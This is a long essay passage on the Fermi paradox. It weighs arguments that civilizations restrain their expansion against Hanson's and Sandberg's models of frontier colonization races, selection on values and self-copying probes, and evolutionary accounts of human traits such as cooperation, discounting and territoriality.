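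His first premise is that extra resources bring less and less benefit. Studies he cites found that people's satisfaction with life rises with the logarithm of their income. If going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year raises someone's satisfaction by half a point, the next half point takes another $40,000, and the one after that another $80,000. His second premise is that this makes cooperation worthwhile. Like the vampire bats, a hunter loses little by sharing surplus food, and the companion he feeds may save him later. Vallstrom concludes that old civilizations, including any artificial beings that replace them, may be so rich and cooperative that they have no reason to take a whole galaxy.

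He gives a formula for the value of duplication. If each of n independent attempts at something succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a civilization wants a refuge that would survive some disaster, and that each refuge has a 90% chance of doing so. With p = 0.9:

| Refuges | Chance that at least one survives | Gain from the last one |
|---|---|---|
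| 1 | 90% | 90 points |
| 2 | 99% | 9 points |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| 4 | 99.99% | 0.09 points |

Vallstrom calls these returns logarithmic, but they shrink faster, because a logarithm rises without limit and a probability cannot exceed 100%. If disasters struck each refuge independently, a civilization that wanted only safety might reasonably stop after three or four refuges. But a single supernova could destroy several neighboring refuges, which is a reason to place some far away.

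If ten billion lives depended on at least one refuge surviving, a fourth refuge would still save nine million people on average. Whether it was worth building would depend on its cost, which self-copying probes like Tipler's could keep low.

The formula also leaves out what the settlers gain. A rich civilization may gain almost nothing from a thousandth planet, but it is the first planet for the people who settle there. If the aim is to have more descendants, the returns don't diminish, because ten thousand planets can support about ten thousand times as many people as one.

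Vallstrom's argument is more convincing about energy than about territory. Researchers quoted by Centauri Dreams doubt that a civilization would need much of its star's output, even for interstellar travel. That would explain why nobody has built a galaxy-wide power system, but a species could still settle many worlds and use little energy on each.

### Does culture free intelligent beings from the urge to spread?

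According to Astronomy's *Why we aren’t alone in the universe — but might as well be* (2024), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig argues that intelligent species differ from other organisms because they have culture, which changes much faster than genes. Humans moved into cold climates by making clothes and houses, without first evolving fur. Their behavior is therefore not bound by the biological tendency to fill every niche, as falling birth rates show.

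Totschnig then argues that intelligent species have good reason to limit their expansion. They can reproduce faster than they can find and settle new planets, so unlimited expansion would lead to conflict, and their weapons would become more dangerous over time. He expects them to foresee this and develop customs and institutions that restrict their spread.

Culture shows that expansion is not inevitable, but it can encourage expansion as easily as restraint. Amish customs, for example, favor large families. Likewise, a civilization that fears conflict with its neighbors might stay small, or it might claim the surrounding stars before anyone else does.

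Totschnig recognizes that if even a small fraction of civilizations spread as fast as they could, they would overwhelm the rest and become noticeable. He therefore concludes that essentially all civilizations limit themselves. But the reasons he gives suggest that many civilizations would restrain themselves, not all.

### What would have to be true of every civilization

Suppose a thousand civilizations have arisen in the Galaxy, and each has a 99% chance of never sending out settlers who keep spreading. If their choices are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Each would need a 99.93% chance of holding back for the Galaxy to have even odds of remaining unsettled. If only ten civilizations have ever arisen, 93% is enough for even odds, but then intelligent life is so rare that Hart was nearly right.

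If all civilizations faced the same cause of restraint, their choices would not be independent, and each of these writers is in effect proposing such a cause. It would have to stop every civilization before it founded a colony that could found others. It would have to restrain every group within the civilization for as long as the civilization could build starships, because a few emigrants could start the expansion. It would also have to limit territory, since low birth rates or modest energy use at home would not keep a ship from leaving. Neither intelligence nor survival obviously guarantees any of this.

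Wright and colleagues note that faster-than-light communication would make universal restraint easier, because one culture could then govern a galaxy. Without it, a civilization that wanted to stop all others from expanding would itself have to spread through the Galaxy, keeping ships or machines near every star where another might arise.

Restraint could explain the silence more easily if expansion tends to die out by itself. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, Gros drops the assumption that colonies inherit all the characteristics of the civilization that founded them. Suppose that each expanding world founds two colonies, and that each colony has a 40% chance of wanting to expand too. The number of expanding worlds then falls by a fifth on average in each generation, and a species founds about ten colonies in all before it stops. If the chance is 60%, the number rises by a fifth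 instead, and the expansion may never end. Gros's explanation therefore requires the urge to expand to stay weak from one generation of colonies to the next, even though only the colonies that keep the urge go on to found others.

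## Would competition between the stars favour the fastest colonists?

An expansion that is dying out on average can still recover if colonies differ in their urge to expand and pass the difference on. Suppose 100 worlds are sending out settlers, and every world that expands founds two colonies. For 90 of the original worlds, each colony has a 40% chance of wanting to expand, which is too low to keep the expansion going. For the other ten, the chance is 60%. If later colonies inherit these chances, then after 20 generations the 90 less eager worlds have on average about one expanding descendant between them, and the ten eager ones have more than 380.

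Hanson (1998) took this reasoning further in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, arguing that the colonists who spread fastest would be at the front, whatever the rest want. This is frontier selection, as happened with Australia's toads. The commons of his title is the supply of empty stars, which go to whoever lands first.

### Hanson's race

Hanson calls the places worth settling oases and the craft that settle them seeds. A seed lands at an empty oasis, such as a star, and builds up an economy there, and the new colony later launches seeds of its own. Colonists can choose how long to wait before launching, how far and how fast to send the seeds, and how tough to make them. At the leading edge, Hanson argues, the only choices that survive are those that solve this problem:

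maximize x/T subject to G = R/(C·A) ≥ 1

- x is the distance a seed travels from one oasis to the next.
- T is the time from one landing to the next. It equals s + x/v, where s is the time a colony spends at its oasis before launching and v is the speed of the seeds.
- R is the stock of resources that the colony has built up after time s, less the fixed cost of its launching equipment.
- C is the cost of one more seed.
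- A is the number of seeds a colony has to launch for one to survive the flight, on average.
- G is the number of seeds from each colony that survive, on average.

The speed of the front is x/T. A colony can produce R/C seeds, of which R/(CA) survive. The condition G ≥ 1 means that each colony at least replaces itself, without which the line would die out.

Suppose that seeds fly 10 light-years at a tenth of the speed of light, that each costs one unit of resources, and that one in 1,000 survives. A new colony starts with one unit and doubles its stock every 10 years. It needs 1,000 units to launch 1,000 seeds, which takes just under ten doublings, or about 100 years. The flight takes another 100 years. The front therefore moves 10 light-years every 200 years, or at about 0.05c, where c is the speed of light. (Hanson had longer hops in mind, in which seeds fly past many stars before they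 land.)

A colony could wait another ten years, launch 2,000 seeds and found two colonies instead of one. If its descendants did the same, their number would double in every generation. But each generation would take 210 years instead of 200, so these colonists would fall behind others who launched as soon as they could expect one survivor. Hanson concludes that at a stable leading edge G is exactly 1, and growth at the oases only makes up for the losses between them. On a curved front, slightly more than one seed per colony has to survive, because there is more space ahead than behind.

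The colonists can use the same arithmetic to decide how to build their seeds. Doubling the flight speed to 0.2c would save 50 years, enough time for a colony to double its stock five times. Faster seeds are therefore worth building unless they require more than 32 times the total resources per survivor. If tougher seeds halved the risk in each light-year, a colony would have to launch only about 32 seeds per survivor instead of 1,000, so it could put up to 32 times the resources into each one.

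Hanson also worked out when colonists should leave. In the example, the number of surviving seeds halves with each light-year, so doubling the stock once more extends the range by one light-year. This takes ten years of growth and ten years of flight. Suppose that each colony also loses 20 years to braking and setting up before it starts to grow. A longer hop spreads this delay over a greater distance, so colonists advance faster if they keep growing and aim farther. This changes once growth slows. A hop of ten light-years takes an average of 22 years per light-year. If the next doubling would take 20 years, an eleventh light-year would add 30 years, so the colony should launch.

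Hanson's assumptions imply that colonists would not leave their home system in earnest until growth there had begun to slow. An observer might think that a civilization still growing quickly at home was restraining its expansion when it was only delaying it.

### What restraint costs a colonist

Some colonists might spend part of their wealth on other things, or develop their new home slowly. The table shows how much of a disadvantage this is if everything else in the example stays the same.

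| Colony | Growth before launch | Time per generation | Speed of front | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends everything on seeds | 100 years | 200 years | 0.050c | none |
| Keeps 10% of its final stock | 101 years | 201 years | 0.050c | 0.8% |
| Keeps 50% | 110 years | 210 years | 0.048c | 5% |
| Keeps 90% | 133 years | 233 years | 0.043c | 14% |
| Grows at half the rate | 199 years | 299 years | 0.033c | 33% |

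By the time the fastest colonists have gone 1,000 light-years, those who keep 90% are about 143 light-years behind, and those who grow at half the rate are about 333 light-years behind. Both groups are no longer at the frontier, because other colonists already hold the good stars ahead of them. Even those who keep only 10% are nearly one hop behind.

Competition would select against luxury, but more strongly against restraint in the use of resources. A colony that doubles its wealth every ten years can replace half of it in ten years, so keeping a large share of its final stock for itself sets it back only a little. Growing slowly sets it back much more. A colony that strips its system as fast as it can and then spends nine tenths of the proceeds on concert halls stays well ahead of one that develops its system at half the speed to spare the landscape.

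Slower colonists may still gain something. Hanson allows for later waves that live on what the first one left, such as resources too slow to develop. A wave that starts at the same place and time as the leaders but moves at 79% of their speed has reached about half as much space at any given time, because volume grows with the cube of distance.

### What the wave leaves behind

In Hanson's 1998 model, colonists who fall behind the frontier inherit the aims of ancestors who raced, so they hurry to catch up instead of settling down to build lasting societies. They find fewer empty oases, so they wait longer before launching and fall farther behind with each generation. The region behind them ends up quiet, with its quickly usable resources gone and the rest untouched. Hanson compares it to a forest after a fire has burned the kindling but spared the big trunks.

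Hanson suggested that such a wave might already have passed the Earth. Gathering most of a star's light or extracting its mass could take too long to help in a race, so the colonists would have left the stars looking natural. They could also have missed a few systems, including ours. As tests, Hanson proposed that astronomers should see a wall of fresh colonization at some distance and should find fewer nearby resources of the kind that supports fast growth than physics predicts. They might also find abandoned mines or the wreckage of seeds. When he wrote, nobody had looked carefully enough to find any of these or rule them out.

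Hanson later undercut this explanation himself in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a chapter published in 2008. A colony need not use up everything when it launches its seeds, he points out, and a few colonists could stay behind to develop what remains. If this happened at only a few oases, the people there could soon resettle the whole neighborhood, and the region would be full of activity instead of empty. He thinks this likely, because selection at the frontier acts only weakly against leaving a little behind. The table supports this, since a colony that keeps a tenth of its stock loses less than 1% of its speed. To reconcile such a wave with a sky that looks untouched, Hanson could only suggest that powerful weapons might have driven the survivors into hiding.

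Conditions in the interior then depend on the aims of those who chose to stay. They could be restrained, since they no longer have to keep up with anyone. But the first settlers to stop would have more empty oases around them than later ones, and any who wanted to fill these could do so before their restrained neighbors objected.

### What the model assumes

The 2008 chapter sets out in plain words what has to be true for the race to take place:

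1. Colonists differ in their aims and habits, and each colony largely inherits those of its founders.
2. The race goes on for many generations.
3. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star.
4. No central authority controls the colonists, or makes them all alike, before they get out of reach.
5. Technology has almost stopped improving, and everyone has it.
6. Settled oases can defend themselves cheaply, and neighboring oases gain little by pooling their resources.

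Hanson gives at least a 5% chance that the model as a whole will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants a million years from now. He offers it as a baseline for comparison and says he is neither recommending this future nor warning against it.

On the last assumption in the list, he acknowledges that in recent human history people far behind a frontier have competed well with those on it. A large city can make things that a thousand scattered farms cannot, so the frontier often depends on the interior. If groups of stars had a similar advantage over single ones, a slower and denser civilization might catch up with the leaders. The distances between stars make this unlikely but don't rule it out.

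Central control is possible only for a limited time. While the home system is still growing and inventing, it can send better ships after anyone who leaves without permission. Suppose a ship left a century ago at 0.1c and is now 10 light-years away. Pursuers flying at 0.2c catch it in another 100 years. If technology has matured and they can manage only 0.11c, the chase takes 1,000 years. By then the fugitives have traveled 110 light-years and may have founded several colonies on the way. A civilization that wants to restrain its emigrants must therefore act before the first of them leave or soon after.

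Hanson expects that an intense race to colonize could favor groups of related colonies that cooperate. They would advance together, keep outsiders away, and agree on who will land where so that they don't waste seeds on the same star. As with the early human hunters, cooperation would help the group take territory.

### Racing first and pursuing other aims later

A civilization that cares about something other than expansion could imitate the fastest colonists until the race is over. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* credits Carl Shulman with the first argument of this kind, in 2012. Suppose two neighboring civilizations set out at the same time, one wanting only territory and the other wanting as many people as possible to live happy lives. The second can send out probes that are just as fast but carry extra instructions to build homes for happy people once no empty stars remain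 within reach.

Those instructions would add almost nothing to the load of a probe that already has to carry a factory's worth of technical knowledge. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after 10 billion light-years, which is less than it might lose through an unlucky collision or a badly placed star. Even this handicap would eventually decide the race in an endless universe, but in ours cosmic expansion is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race ends while the two civilizations are still nearly level.

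This argument is persuasive about what finally happens to the stars, but it gives little reason to expect restraint. The civilization that wants happy people keeps its aims only because it takes territory as quickly as its rival, so Hart would have as much reason to expect its probes here as anyone else's. The strategy is also useless to a civilization whose aim is restraint itself, because people who want to leave other planets wild can't strip them first.

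The probes must also keep to their instructions for billions of years. Animals' genes change by accident in every generation, but machines can store several copies of a message and compare them. Suppose a program has a billion bits, and each stored bit has a one in a million chance of going wrong between one copying and the next. With five copies and a majority vote, the chance of any error in the program is about one in 100 million per generation. Over a line of 10,000 generations, the chance of any error is about one in 10,000, and more copies would lower that chance further.

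Such precision would leave selection at the frontier with little new variation to act on. It would not remove the initial variation that arises when several groups with different aims launch their own probes. It also protects only the text of the instructions. Colonists clever enough to run an economy might reinterpret their orders or reason that they need not follow them, and comparing stored copies would reveal no error.

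### Few long jumps instead of many short hops

Frontier selection takes time to separate fast colonists from slightly slower ones. After two or three generations, the difference would be too small to notice. But crossing 100,000 light-years in 10-light-year hops takes 10,000 generations, and over that distance a line of colonies that is only 0.1% slower ends up 100 light-years behind.

In 2013 Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg outlined an expansion with very few generations. A civilization uses a small part of its solar system to send self-copying probes directly to every galaxy it can reach, and each probe that arrives repeats the process to settle the stars around it. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, contrasts this with Hanson's many short hops, which give competition much more opportunity to change the colonists. If the long jumps are possible, the colonists' aims will be close to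 those of whoever launched the probes. Hanson assumes they are not, because no seed can reliably and quickly travel a million light-years in one voyage, but nobody knows whether he is right.

Sandberg also found that extra resources soon stop buying extra speed. Suppose that a civilization turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest perfectly into the energy that launches them. Their speed is then

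v = c√(1 − f²)

If 40% of the mass goes into energy, f is 0.6 and the probes fly at 0.8c. If 90% goes into energy, they reach 0.995c, but there are only a sixth as many of them. More than twice as much energy therefore makes them about a quarter faster. Dust and radiation also limit how fast the probes can travel, because at such speeds a grain of dust hits with the energy of a bomb.

For this reason, Sandberg does not expect fast settlement to use up much of what it reaches. By his figures, one solar system has enough mass to send probes with the combined mass of a large asteroid to each of ten billion stars, at about 96% of the speed of light. He makes an exception for rivals who have already reached the speed limit. They might launch huge numbers of unreliable probes in the hope that one gets through first.

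In his model, whoever takes the nearest resources still has an advantage. Two groups from the same system race to a destination 200 light-years away. One has 80% of the system's resources, leaves at once at 0.83c and arrives after 240 years. The other can reach only 0.55c, so a direct trip would take it 361 years. But if it first settles the nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. The richer group could have kept its lead by doing the same, so either group risks losing the race if it leaves the nearby stars unsettled.

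Long jumps therefore weaken Hanson's prediction that racing will reshape the colonists' aims. They also make expansion easier, because a single decision to launch can lead to the settlement of a galaxy before selection has time to change those aims.

### Could agreements or strong defenses stop the race?

The change from hunting to farming shows how competition can produce a result that hardly anybody wanted. According to Assadi, early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per hectare. The larger farming populations won most of the fights over land, so hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Assadi calls a future of this kind evolutionary, and gives the spread of colonists who live only to reproduce as a possible example. He names three conditions that could prevent such a future: a world government, strong agreements between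 independent groups, and a strong advantage for defenders.

A world government could forbid colonists to race, but it would have to exist before they got out of reach, and it would have to last. Assadi points out that a government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

Agreements can work without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licenses, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved one spot along each day. They monitored each other and punished violators themselves. Colonists light-years apart could not watch each other like this, but Assadi discusses a possible substitute: robots that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. If every ship carried one, enforcement would not depend on orders from home, and the speed of light would be much less of an obstacle.

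The rivals would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the robots. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote software for an imaginary nuclear weapons inspection. Each program had to look honest to expert judges while secretly helping one side cheat. The winner's code could pass off an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. One such cheat aboard a starship could be enough to start the race.

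A strong defense lets people ignore their competitors. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years after farming had spread across the mainland, because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Space might also favor defenders. Sandberg assumes that settlers could destroy their resources before an invader seized them, leaving nothing worth attacking for. But a defense protects only what its owners already hold. The Andamanese had no influence over the rest of Asia, and a restrained civilization might likewise live safely at home for billions of years while others filled the Galaxy around it.

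Assadi does not estimate how likely any of this is, but he shows how readers can combine their own estimates. Suppose someone gives each of the three conditions a 50% chance of arising if the earlier ones fail. The chance that all three fail is then 12.5%. If that person thinks competition would otherwise decide the outcome, they should put the chance that it does at 12.5% or more. To bring the chance that all three fail below 1%, they would have to be about 79% confident in each condition. Explaining the Fermi paradox requires more, because a strong defense would not keep the Galaxy empty. One of the other two conditions would have to succeed in every civilization that could build starships.

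### Expanders that avoid notice

Expansion might be gentler if civilizations expect to meet. A civilization that wants to keep spreading as long as possible will eventually reach space that others already occupy. It can then try to drive them out or live among them. War harms both sides, while two civilizations that share a region can both continue to spread. Some philosophers therefore suspect that the most widespread civilizations will be those that get along with their neighbors.

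Such a civilization would have reason to leave little trace. If it dismantled planets or enclosed stars, other species would be less willing to share the region with it. Distant species could also see these large structures, learn where the resources are, and perhaps conclude that the builder intended to take everything. The civilization would therefore limit its use of resources, but not the territory it occupied. This would explain why astronomers see no giant structures, even if quiet probes have spread almost anywhere, possibly including our own Solar System.

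The argument is plausible for old civilizations that live in crowded space. It is weaker at an empty frontier, where the only competitors are other colonists from the same origin. If avoiding notice meant growing at half the usual rate, the colonists in Hanson's race would lose a third of their speed, and colonists who didn't hide would reach the empty stars first. If Sandberg is right that fast probes need few resources, avoiding notice might barely slow them. The argument also depends on neighbors who would rather share than fight, and nobody has any evidence of what such neighbors would be like.

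### Selection among values and among machines

If some values lead to faster expansion, frontier selection will tend to spread those values along with the colonists who hold them. Suppose half of the emigrants launch a probe only after checking that its target has no native life, and the rest launch at once. If the check adds 20 years to a 200-year generation, the careful emigrants spread about 9% more slowly. After enough hops, everyone at the frontier descends from people who did not check, even if none of the careful ones changed their minds.

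Selection for fast colonists can act within a civilization or between civilizations. It is probably stronger within one, where many groups start close together and compete for the same stars. Civilizations that arise far apart affect each other only when their territories meet. If one spreads at 0.99c and another at 0.95c for the same time, the slower one still has 88% as much space as the faster one. Selection within a civilization could end early if its founders fixed their values permanently, for instance by handing control to machines whose goals never change. Only selection between civilizations would then remain.

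How much the frontier changes values depends on whether those values affect how fast a civilization expands. As Shulman argues, people with very different ultimate goals may all have reason to expand first. Selection would hardly favour a civilization that wants happy people over one that wants giant sculptures, or the reverse, as long as both were willing to wait until they had expanded, but it would strongly favour either over a civilization that objects to taking the stars at all.

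A stronger version of the argument holds that competition narrows the range of values long before any species leaves its home planet. Life based on carbon and water may spread more readily than any alternative, and one intelligent species may come to dominate each planet. Within that species, the regions, states, companies and individuals that develop advanced technology first would gain most of the influence over what it sends into space. If similar contests happen everywhere, the founders of spacefaring civilizations might resemble each other more than intelligent beings in general do.

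The early stages of this argument rest on chemistry and ecology, which are the same everywhere, but the later ones rely heavily on the history of one species. For example, the idea that wealthy technology companies would shape the first starfaring machines is based on present-day Earth, and there is little reason to expect companies on other planets. Winning such a contest also depends more on abilities than on particular values, since an ambitious ruler and a patient monastic order might both build good rockets.

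Natural selection could also act on the electronic successors that Rees and Livio expect to escape it, because it requires only copying with inherited differences. Suppose each probe builds two copies of itself and then stops, but one in a million has a fault that makes it build three, and its copies inherit the fault. As long as there are enough empty systems for all of them, the faulty probes will be as numerous as the normal ones after about 34 generations, even though no engineer intended this and the probes have no desire to spread.

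Rees and Livio could still be right about many artificial beings. A machine that repairs itself but never copies itself has no descendants for selection to act on, and it could remain content for as long as its star lasts. But such a machine stays where it is, and machines have to multiply to settle the Galaxy. Once they do, frontier selection can act on any differences their copies inherit.

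## Which features of the human mind come from our particular ancestry?

Competition at the frontier can act only on the dispositions that the first settlers bring, and an evolved species gets these from its ancestors. In *Comparative Social Theory*, the biologist E. O. Wilson (1979) imagines a civilization of large-brained termites to illustrate how different these dispositions could be. In the termites' morality, darkness is lovely, workers who breed are wicked, and the sick gladly let others eat them. Wilson concludes that human nature takes up only a tiny part of the range open to intelligent species. His termites would limit births more strictly than any human society has, and most of them would think it right, but their colonies would still fight wars with one another.

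### Where seven human traits may have come from

**Long childhood and few offspring.** In 2000 the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his colleagues argued that human childhood grew longer when our ancestors turned to foods such as meat, nuts and deep roots, which take years of practice to get. In the hunter-gatherer societies they studied, people ate more than they produced until they were nearly 20. Because children depend on others for so long, human mothers raise fewer of them than most animals do, but they raise more than other apes because grandmothers and others help. A woman who gives birth every three and a half years for 20 years has about six children, while a chimpanzee that gives birth every five and a half years over the same period has about four.

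**Care for strangers.** The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy traces human kindness to this shared child-rearing, since a baby passed between several carers has to win them over, and the carers have to want to help. In 2014 Judith Burkart and colleagues tested 15 primate species with a device that let an animal deliver food to its group without getting any itself. The most generous species were those in which others help the mother most, including small monkeys such as marmosets. But marmosets help their own group, so something else must have extended human care to outsiders. One possible cause is that hunter-gatherer bands consist mostly of people who are not close relatives and who often move between bands.

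**Shared intentions.** The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that early humans came to depend on food they could get only by working together, so those who were good at forming joint plans ate better. In a 2006 experiment by Felix Warneken and colleagues, an adult suddenly stopped playing a shared game. Toddlers tried to bring the adult back in, but the young chimpanzees, of which there were only three, never did.

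**Concern for reputation.** If people choose whom they cooperate with, those with a bad reputation get less food. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm adds that hunter-gatherers gossip about bullies and cheats, shun them and occasionally kill them, which would have favored people who cared what others thought. Jan Engelmann and colleagues found in 2012 that five-year-olds stole less and shared more when another child was watching, but that being watched by another chimpanzee did not change how chimpanzees behaved.

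**Group loyalty and hostility.** Wilson came to believe that loyalty to one's group and hostility toward outsiders evolved through competition between groups that contained unrelated people as well as relatives, according to Harvard Gazette's *Survival of the selfless* (2012). In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles simulated small groups that sometimes fought. In their simulation, generosity toward one's own group and hostility toward outsiders could spread only together, because groups with both tended to win. This explanation works only if early hunter-gatherers fought wars often, and archaeologists disagree about how often they did.

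**Curiosity.** The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks a long, protected childhood gives the young time to explore while adults provide for them. Orangutan behavior lends this some support. Wild orangutans mostly avoid unfamiliar objects, but those in zoos, where they are safe and well fed, readily investigate them.

**Discounting of the future.** A child carries half of a parent's genes, so a benefit to the child a generation from now is worth half as much to those genes as the same benefit to the parent today. The anthropologist Alan Rogers used this in 1994 to work out how strongly selection should make people prefer the present. In a population of constant size, the yearly discount rate is

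r = ln 2 / T

where T is the length of a generation in years. With generations of 30 years, r is about 2.3%, and a benefit ten generations away counts for about a thousandth as much as one today. Wilson reached a similar conclusion without the formula. He thought natural selection had led people to plan for a few generations at most, so a slow disaster several centuries away would not move them to act.

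A species with 300-year generations would discount the future at only 0.23% a year. That patience might lead it to ration a resource long before humans would worry about it. But it would also make starships more attractive, because a reward at the end of a 100-year flight would keep 79% of its value for that species and only 10% for us.

All of these accounts depend on details of primate life, such as helpless babies and food that one hunter could not catch alone. The accounts are also hard to test, because only one lineage has the full set of traits. *How to create a cultural species* (Nichols, Moll and Mackey, 2021) compares three rival proposals for how such a species arises.

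### Would evolution produce such minds again?

The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould asked in 1989 what would happen if one replayed the history of life from an early point with small changes. He expected a completely different set of animals. This dependence on accidents is called contingency. *Convergent minds*, by Powell, Mikhalevich and Clayton, lists some accidents that affected our own ancestry. *Pikaia*, a small creature and the supposed ancestor of all vertebrates, happened to survive, and so did the fish whose descendants walked on land. Much later, a meteor killed the large dinosaurs and left room for mammals.

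Gould's opponents, of whom the paleontologist Simon Conway Morris is the best known, point to convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages. Octopuses and humans both have camera-like eyes, although their last common ancestor, which lived about 550 million years ago, did not. Conway Morris argues that hardly any of the astronomical number of possible designs work, so evolution repeatedly produces the same few. In the University of Cambridge's *Map of life predicts ET. So where is he?*, he rates the chance of something like a human evolving on a habitable planet as "really pretty high". He adds that even if this happened on only one such planet in a hundred, there would be a very large number of humanlike species.

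Conway Morris also applied his argument from convergent evolution to motives. In *Predicting extraterrestrials*, Conway Morris (2011) calls tool-making species with culture and vocal communication inevitable, and warns that aliens could be very dangerous. Big Think reports his view that they might share our greed and violence and come looking for living space, water and fuel. The convergent evolution of eyes is weak support for this view, because the laws of optics allow only a few ways to form a sharp image, and nobody has found a comparable law that makes an intelligent animal greedy.

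In *Paleontological Tests*, the astronomer Charles Lineweaver (2007) rejects the claim that human-like intelligence is convergent. Responding to evidence that brains have tended to grow relative to bodies over the last 200 million years, he argues that we looked at brains because ours are extreme. An elephant that plotted nose length among its ancestors would find a similar upward trend, but it would be wrong to conclude that evolution favors long noses. In most lineages, relative brain size has hardly changed since they split from ours.

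Brains also grew larger in some other lineages, including dolphins, but Lineweaver argues that these cases were not independent. Even animals that evolved eyes separately did so in roughly the last 500 million years, with many of the same genes, after sharing ancestors for about 3.5 billion years. Beings from another planet would share none of that history. He adds that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without developing radio telescopes.

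However, Lineweaver's fraction measures time, and much of what matters in a brain evolved late. The common ancestor of octopuses and humans had at most a very simple nervous system, so their large brains are better evidence for convergence than those of dolphins and humans, whose ancestors separated only 85 million years ago. His argument from the absence of other technological species also has a gap, because the first such species might prevent a second from arising. He concedes that this might have happened with heads. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions how unique humans are, partly because crows use tools and because Earth might have had two closely related species with human-like intelligence at the same time.

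Conway Morris has since moved closer to Lineweaver on how rare human thought is. In *From Extraterrestrials to Animal Minds* (2022), he argues that animals fall far short of it and that their tool use never builds on earlier advances. He had already said in a talk that animals would never grasp irony or complex numbers. Air & Space Magazine's *Are Humans Freaks of Nature?* notes the tension with his older claim that evolution would produce humanoids elsewhere. Clarke (2022), in *Simon Conway Morris*, asks how human minds could then have evolved from those of other primates. If evolution crossed that gap only once, the many examples of convergence among other animals do not show that it would do so again, or that the resulting minds would resemble ours.

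### Powell's division between minds and culture

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Rachell Powell tries to separate the parts of an animal that would evolve again from those that would not. She told the physicist Sean Carroll on his podcast that people tend to imagine aliens as whole primates or whole octopuses, as if traits always came in the same bundles. She agrees with Gould about bodies. Genes that act early in an embryo affect so many later steps that a lineage can hardly change them, so accidents early in its history become permanent.

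Powell thinks minds have evolved more than once. Brains that control an active body evolved separately in arthropods (such as insects), vertebrates and cephalopods (such as octopuses). All three kinds of brain seem to combine information from the senses into a picture of objects in space. In *Theoretical Implications of Convergent Evolution*, Powell links this ability to senses that form images, including echolocation as well as sight. Bees can learn a rule about whether two things are the same with one sense and apply it to another. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* suggests that there may be only a few ways to build a nervous system that produces flexible behavior.

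Powell argues that rule enforcement also recurs. She defines social norms by their function of keeping a group cooperating, and finds the best nonhuman example in social insects. Subordinate workers enforce rules about breeding against everyone in the colony, whereas in chimpanzees the powerful mostly coerce the weak. The comparison depends on this broad definition, which includes species that cannot agree on new rules. Workers destroy one another's eggs, but they cannot agree to limit fishing or the settlement of other stars. A recurring tendency to police breeding is therefore poor evidence that other species would limit their territory by agreement.

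Powell thinks the rare part is cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves what earlier ones discovered. She doubts that individual humans are smarter than dolphins, and notes that people had modern bodies long before their technology began to advance quickly. At times our ancestors were so few that they could have died out. She concludes that technology needed many unrelated conditions to coincide and could easily never have developed.

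The late start is weaker evidence than it looks. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, after some 97% of our species' existence, but the climate had only just become warm and stable. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault argued from the complexity of stone tools that culture began to accumulate about 600,000 years ago. If they are right, culture grew slowly for a very long time, which is as consistent with a process that speeds itself up as with a run of luck.

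Powell does not expect human morality to be fixed by its origins. She accepts that kindness within groups probably evolved along with hostility between them, but people have extended rights to outsiders when they were safe and had plenty. When people fear scarcity, sometimes because a leader has persuaded them to, they can quickly withdraw those rights. An agreement to limit expansion would then be most likely to fail during a shortage, when it was most needed.

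### Chimpanzees, bonobos and Neanderthals

Chimpanzees and bonobos are equally related to us and separated from each other only one or two million years ago. At Ngogo in Uganda, male chimpanzees patrol their borders and attack neighbors they outnumber. John Mitani and colleagues observed or inferred 21 killings over ten years, after which the group took over land that increased its territory by 22%. As Hanson would expect, more territory led to more young. According to a 2025 follow-up, females had 37 births in the three years after the expansion, compared with 15 in the three years before.

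Bonobo groups often meet peacefully. At Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck found bonobos grooming and sharing food with members of another group. A common explanation is that bonobos live south of the Congo River, where they do not compete with gorillas for food on the ground, so females can stay together and form alliances that keep males in check.

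A technological descendant of chimpanzees might seize territory whenever it outnumbered its neighbors, while a descendant of bonobos might share land along its borders. Both inferences are very weak, because humans share an ancestor with both apes and our behavior ranges from raids to open borders. Being peaceful also doesn't mean that bonobos would limit their own expansion, since they have never had the chance to spread across the river into empty forest. Still, the comparison suggests that a fairly small difference in food supply may be enough to change how a large-brained ape treats its neighbors.

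Neanderthals are a closer comparison. They lived from Spain to southern Siberia for over 300,000 years, made complex tools and looked after injured companions, but they never reached Australia or the Americas. The geneticist Svante Pääbo has wondered whether some inherited restlessness led only our species to sail out of sight of land. If so, a Neanderthal civilization might have restrained its own expansion because it was content with part of one continent.

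A small population would also explain the Neanderthals' limited range. Their genomes show small, isolated populations, and one woman from Siberia had parents as closely related as half-siblings. Such groups would have had few people to spare for new settlements. Our own species also stayed mostly in Africa for its first 200,000 years or so, and an observer at that time would have expected its range to remain limited too. *Homo erectus*, with a smaller brain than either species, reached Java well over a million years ago, so wide expansion did not require a modern human mind.

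### Crows, octopuses and ants

New Caledonian crows cut hooked tools from leaves and twigs, and mostly live in families. Ravens defend territories in pairs, but young ravens without territories recruit others to a carcass so that the owners cannot drive them all away. A technological species descended from birds like these might therefore think of land as family property and form alliances mainly to gain access to land held by others. But the birds give little reason to connect tools with expansion, since New Caledonian crows occupy a few islands, while ravens, which seldom use tools in the wild, live across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

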